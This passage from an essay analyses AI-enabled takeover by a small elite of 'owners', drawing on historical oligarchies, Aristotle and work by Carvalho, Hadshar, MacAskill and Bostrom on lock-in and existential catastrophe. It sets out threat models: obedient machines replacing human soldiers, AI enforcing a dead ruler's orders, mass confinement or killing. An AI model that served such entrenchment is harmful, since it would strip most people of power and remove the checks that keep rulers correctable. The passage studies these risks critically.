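Harsanyi's method can also count powerlessness as a loss of welfare. If living under a master lowered each dependant's welfare by 15 points, to 55, the democracy would rank higher. But the veil doesn't determine how large that loss is, and someone who thinks domination is a minor harm could still choose comfortable dependence from behind it. Carvalho's argument is therefore much stronger against deprivation than against a generous allowance.

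Average welfare can also mislead when it leaves out people who have died. If the owners killed everyone else, average welfare among the survivors would be 100, the highest score in the table. Harsanyi's chooser would not rank this outcome highest, because he or she would almost certainly be one of the victims.

Carvalho thinks people are still partly behind a real veil, because nobody knows yet who the owners will be, and he urges governments to act before that becomes clear. Hadshar adds that most of today's powerful people could also lose out to a rival, so they have a selfish reason to help. But some people know more about their odds. The founder of a leading AI company knows that his chance of becoming an owner is far better than one in a million, and he might take the gamble.

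### How oligarchies have ended

If the owners were sure to lose power within a few decades, all the outcomes except death would be less terrible. Oligarchies can last much longer than that even without AI. Venice's leading families largely closed their Great Council to newcomers in 1297, and their successors governed for five hundred years even though they depended on sailors and shipbuilders.

In *Politics*, Aristotle considered oligarchies less safe than democracies because oligarchs can quarrel with one another as well as with the people. He was writing about small Greek cities in the fourth century BC, but later oligarchies have had many of the same weaknesses.

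Oligarchs need other people to work and fight for them. Aristotle thought Athens's democracy grew stronger because the common people who served in its fleet won the battle of Salamis. Oligarchs who did not trust the people could hire mercenaries, but their commander might make himself tyrant, as Timophanes did at Corinth. Aristotle adds that oligarchs who feared this sometimes gave the people a share in government, because they needed them as soldiers.

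AI would weaken this cause of collapse more than any other, because owners with obedient machines would need neither the people nor the mercenaries. A disloyal engineer could still seize the machines, as Timophanes seized Corinth, but ordinary people would still have no share in government under the new ruler.

Many regimes have fallen when power passed to a successor. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, and within three years of his death in 1975 the country had a democratic constitution. Inheritance can also divide a ruling class. Aristotle describes two brothers in Hestiaea who fell out over their father's property. The popular party backed the poorer brother, the wealthy backed the richer one, and the quarrel spread to the whole city.

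AI could weaken this cause in two ways. Carvalho suggests that the elite might keep research on ageing to itself, so owners might live much longer than other people. Hadshar points out that a government run by AI could keep following a dead ruler's values. For example, the founder of an allowance fund might order its machines never to pay a certain district, and the order would stay in force if the founder's heirs could not change the software.

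In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that several developments, including the first immortal beings and AI-enforced institutions, could fix the course of the future for a very long time. He thinks such developments are fairly likely within our lifetimes, though he is not confident in the argument. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier work, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality alone would be enough. A ruler who lived for a thousand years might still change his mind or lose a power struggle. Rulers might also hesitate to bind their heirs with a machine that could misread their orders in circumstances they hadn't foreseen.

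The rulers would probably still quarrel in an AI-run economy, since thousands of owners would have land, chips and seats on any shared council to fight over. In the past such quarrels sometimes helped ordinary people. Aristotle says that people oppressed by oligarchs will accept any champion, especially one from the oligarchy itself, such as Lygdamis of Naxos. But Lygdamis then became tyrant, so the people gained little from him.

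Carvalho expects citizens to need this kind of help, either from rivalry between elite factions or from one sympathetic faction. He also fears that AI could unite the elite's interests and lead it to give up elections, which have helped its factions share power. Even if the factions kept quarrelling, they might not seek the public's support. The poorer brother in Hestiaea wanted supporters who could vote or fight, but an owner with the same problem might build more machines instead. A war between two automated armies could also kill the people living between them.

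Outside rivals have ended some of the worst regimes. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power after they had killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979. Napoleon's army ended the Venetian republic. AI might remove this danger to rulers, depending on how many great powers were left. Hadshar describes how one country or company might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and a single global ruler would have no outside enemies. If several powers survived, invasion would still be possible, but an invader who also needed nobody's labour might care more about gaining the land than about the people living there.

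Hanson argues that no power could rule forever, because even one that dominated the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a limit so distant would not help people living under the owners, for whom even a century of such rule would be too long.

### Existential catastrophe and unrecoverable dystopia

Philosophers who study threats to humanity's whole future call a disaster of this kind that cannot be undone an "existential catastrophe." In a definition that Carvalho quotes, Bostrom counts a risk as existential if it could wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruin most of its potential to develop well, so an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone.

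In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides these catastrophes into three kinds. Humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse and never recover, or people could end up in an unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, Ord sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. He calls a dystopia enforced if only some do, desired if most do, and undesired if nobody does. Brain's cubes would be an enforced dystopia. Virtual worlds that kept most people contented might be a desired one. An undesired dystopia could arise if every state wanted to support its people but cut that support to keep up with rivals.

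In 2002, Bostrom described something close to the scenarios here. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could choose the AI's goals and form a world government. The future might then reflect only that group's values. He called this a "shriek", his term for a future that achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable, but added that whether it turned out that way would depend on the group's values.

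Permanent forced labour for most of humanity would clearly be an unrecoverable dystopia. So would permanent confinement in places like the cubes, at least in the view of anyone who thinks freedom is a large part of a good life. Forced labour is less likely to be permanent, because owners would have less use for it as robots improved.

Mass killing is a less obvious case of existential catastrophe, because the term describes how much of humanity's future is lost. If the owners killed everyone else but their own descendants refilled the world, most of humanity's potential would survive. The murder of more than eight billion people might then not count as an existential catastrophe, even though it would be as bad as any crime in history. It would count if the survivors remained a few thousand people forever or built a cruel society.

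Comfortable dependence is the most disputed case. Well-fed people with friends and hobbies have lives of some value, so their world does not fit Ord's phrase "little or no value" very well. But according to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might consider even a world where everyone lived like today's most privileged people a dystopia if far better worlds had been possible. By that standard, many futures without any owners would count too. Someone who objects mainly to domination would call permanent dependence a grave wrong, whether or not it is an existential catastrophe.

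People living through a takeover could not be sure it was permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) therefore considers defining such a catastrophe by how much value people should expect to lose, given what they know at the time. A small change in the owners' yearly risk of losing power could greatly change that expected loss. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.01 per cent, the regime would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long.

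Greaves also notes that some people doubt human extinction would be very bad, for instance because they don't think it harms anyone to never be born. Even they are likely to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe, since the people living under it would exist and suffer.

### If the owners were kind

Hadshar gives reasons why such a future might still go well. Machines could make ordinary people richer than today's richest, if the rulers allowed it. Rulers who could never lose power would have no practical reason to torture dissidents or ban newspapers. The rulers might also be unusually capable and well-meaning, perhaps because they had taken power reluctantly to stop others from building dangerous AI. Hadshar does not find these arguments especially convincing but thinks they deserve some weight.

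The argument about repression is a reason for hope, because much of the cruelty of past dictators came from fear. But it applies only once the owners feel completely safe, and they might do terrible things to reach that point. Even then, cruelty that comes from spite or ideology would remain.

Some rulers have given up power without a revolution. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan planned his country's move to democracy, although many of his subjects preferred royal rule. He gave up the throne in 2006, and Bhutan elected a parliament in 2008. But around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were forced out of Bhutan during his reign. A ruler can be generous to most people and still exclude a whole group, as in the society with a forgotten district.

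If owners shared widely, total welfare could be very high. With the invented scores above, eight billion dependants at 70 would be much better off in total than the same number of free people at 60. A person who cared only about total welfare should prefer the dependants' society, provided it lasted. But Hadshar suggests it might not remain good, because rulers tend to stop questioning their own views. If the Romans had been able to make their views permanent, slavery might still be legal. A society with many centres of power is more likely to contain somebody who notices such a mistake and can do something about it.

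### How one outcome could become another

Support can turn into confinement when the people who pay for it change. Under England's old poor laws, parishes gave many poor people money or bread at home. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more of the middle class the vote but left out most of the poor. Two years later, Parliament passed a new poor law that aimed to help able-bodied people only if they entered a workhouse. Families who entered had to live apart, wear uniforms and work. Many parishes went on giving help at home, partly because it was cheaper and partly because people resisted.

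Something similar could happen to the former payroll clerk. Suppose the founder of her fund is kind and pays her well for thirty years. His heirs have never met anyone who lives on an allowance, and they resent the cost. They halve the payments, so she can no longer afford her flat, and offer her a free room in a guarded block. Later they want the land under the block for a power station. By then she depends on their kitchens for every meal, so they could kill her by closing them.

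Hadshar explains that good intentions might not last, because once rulers were secure, they would lose nothing by breaking their promises whenever other people's interests became inconvenient. Carvalho imagines a more extreme outcome, in which people retreat into virtual worlds until only a tiny elite and its machines are left. He doesn't explain each step. People absorbed in virtual worlds would be easier to get rid of but also less of a threat, so the elite would need some other motive for doing so, such as wanting their land.

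Ordinary people could also move to a better outcome. An owner who no longer needed forced workers might free them and pay them an allowance. Rulers might restore elections, much as the king of Bhutan introduced them. But a change for the worse could be impossible to reverse, and this matters more the longer the owners stay in power. If each new ruler has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to let the population die, the chance of at least one such ruler is 40 per cent after ten rulers and 64 per cent after twenty.

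That calculation leaves out reformers. If each new ruler were also 5 per cent likely to give up power for good, people would be equally likely to end up free or dead in the long run. If reformers were twice as common as killers, the chance of death would still be one in three. These odds hold only if reform is as hard to reverse as killing. If a ruler restored the vote but kept command of the machines, the next ruler could take the vote away.
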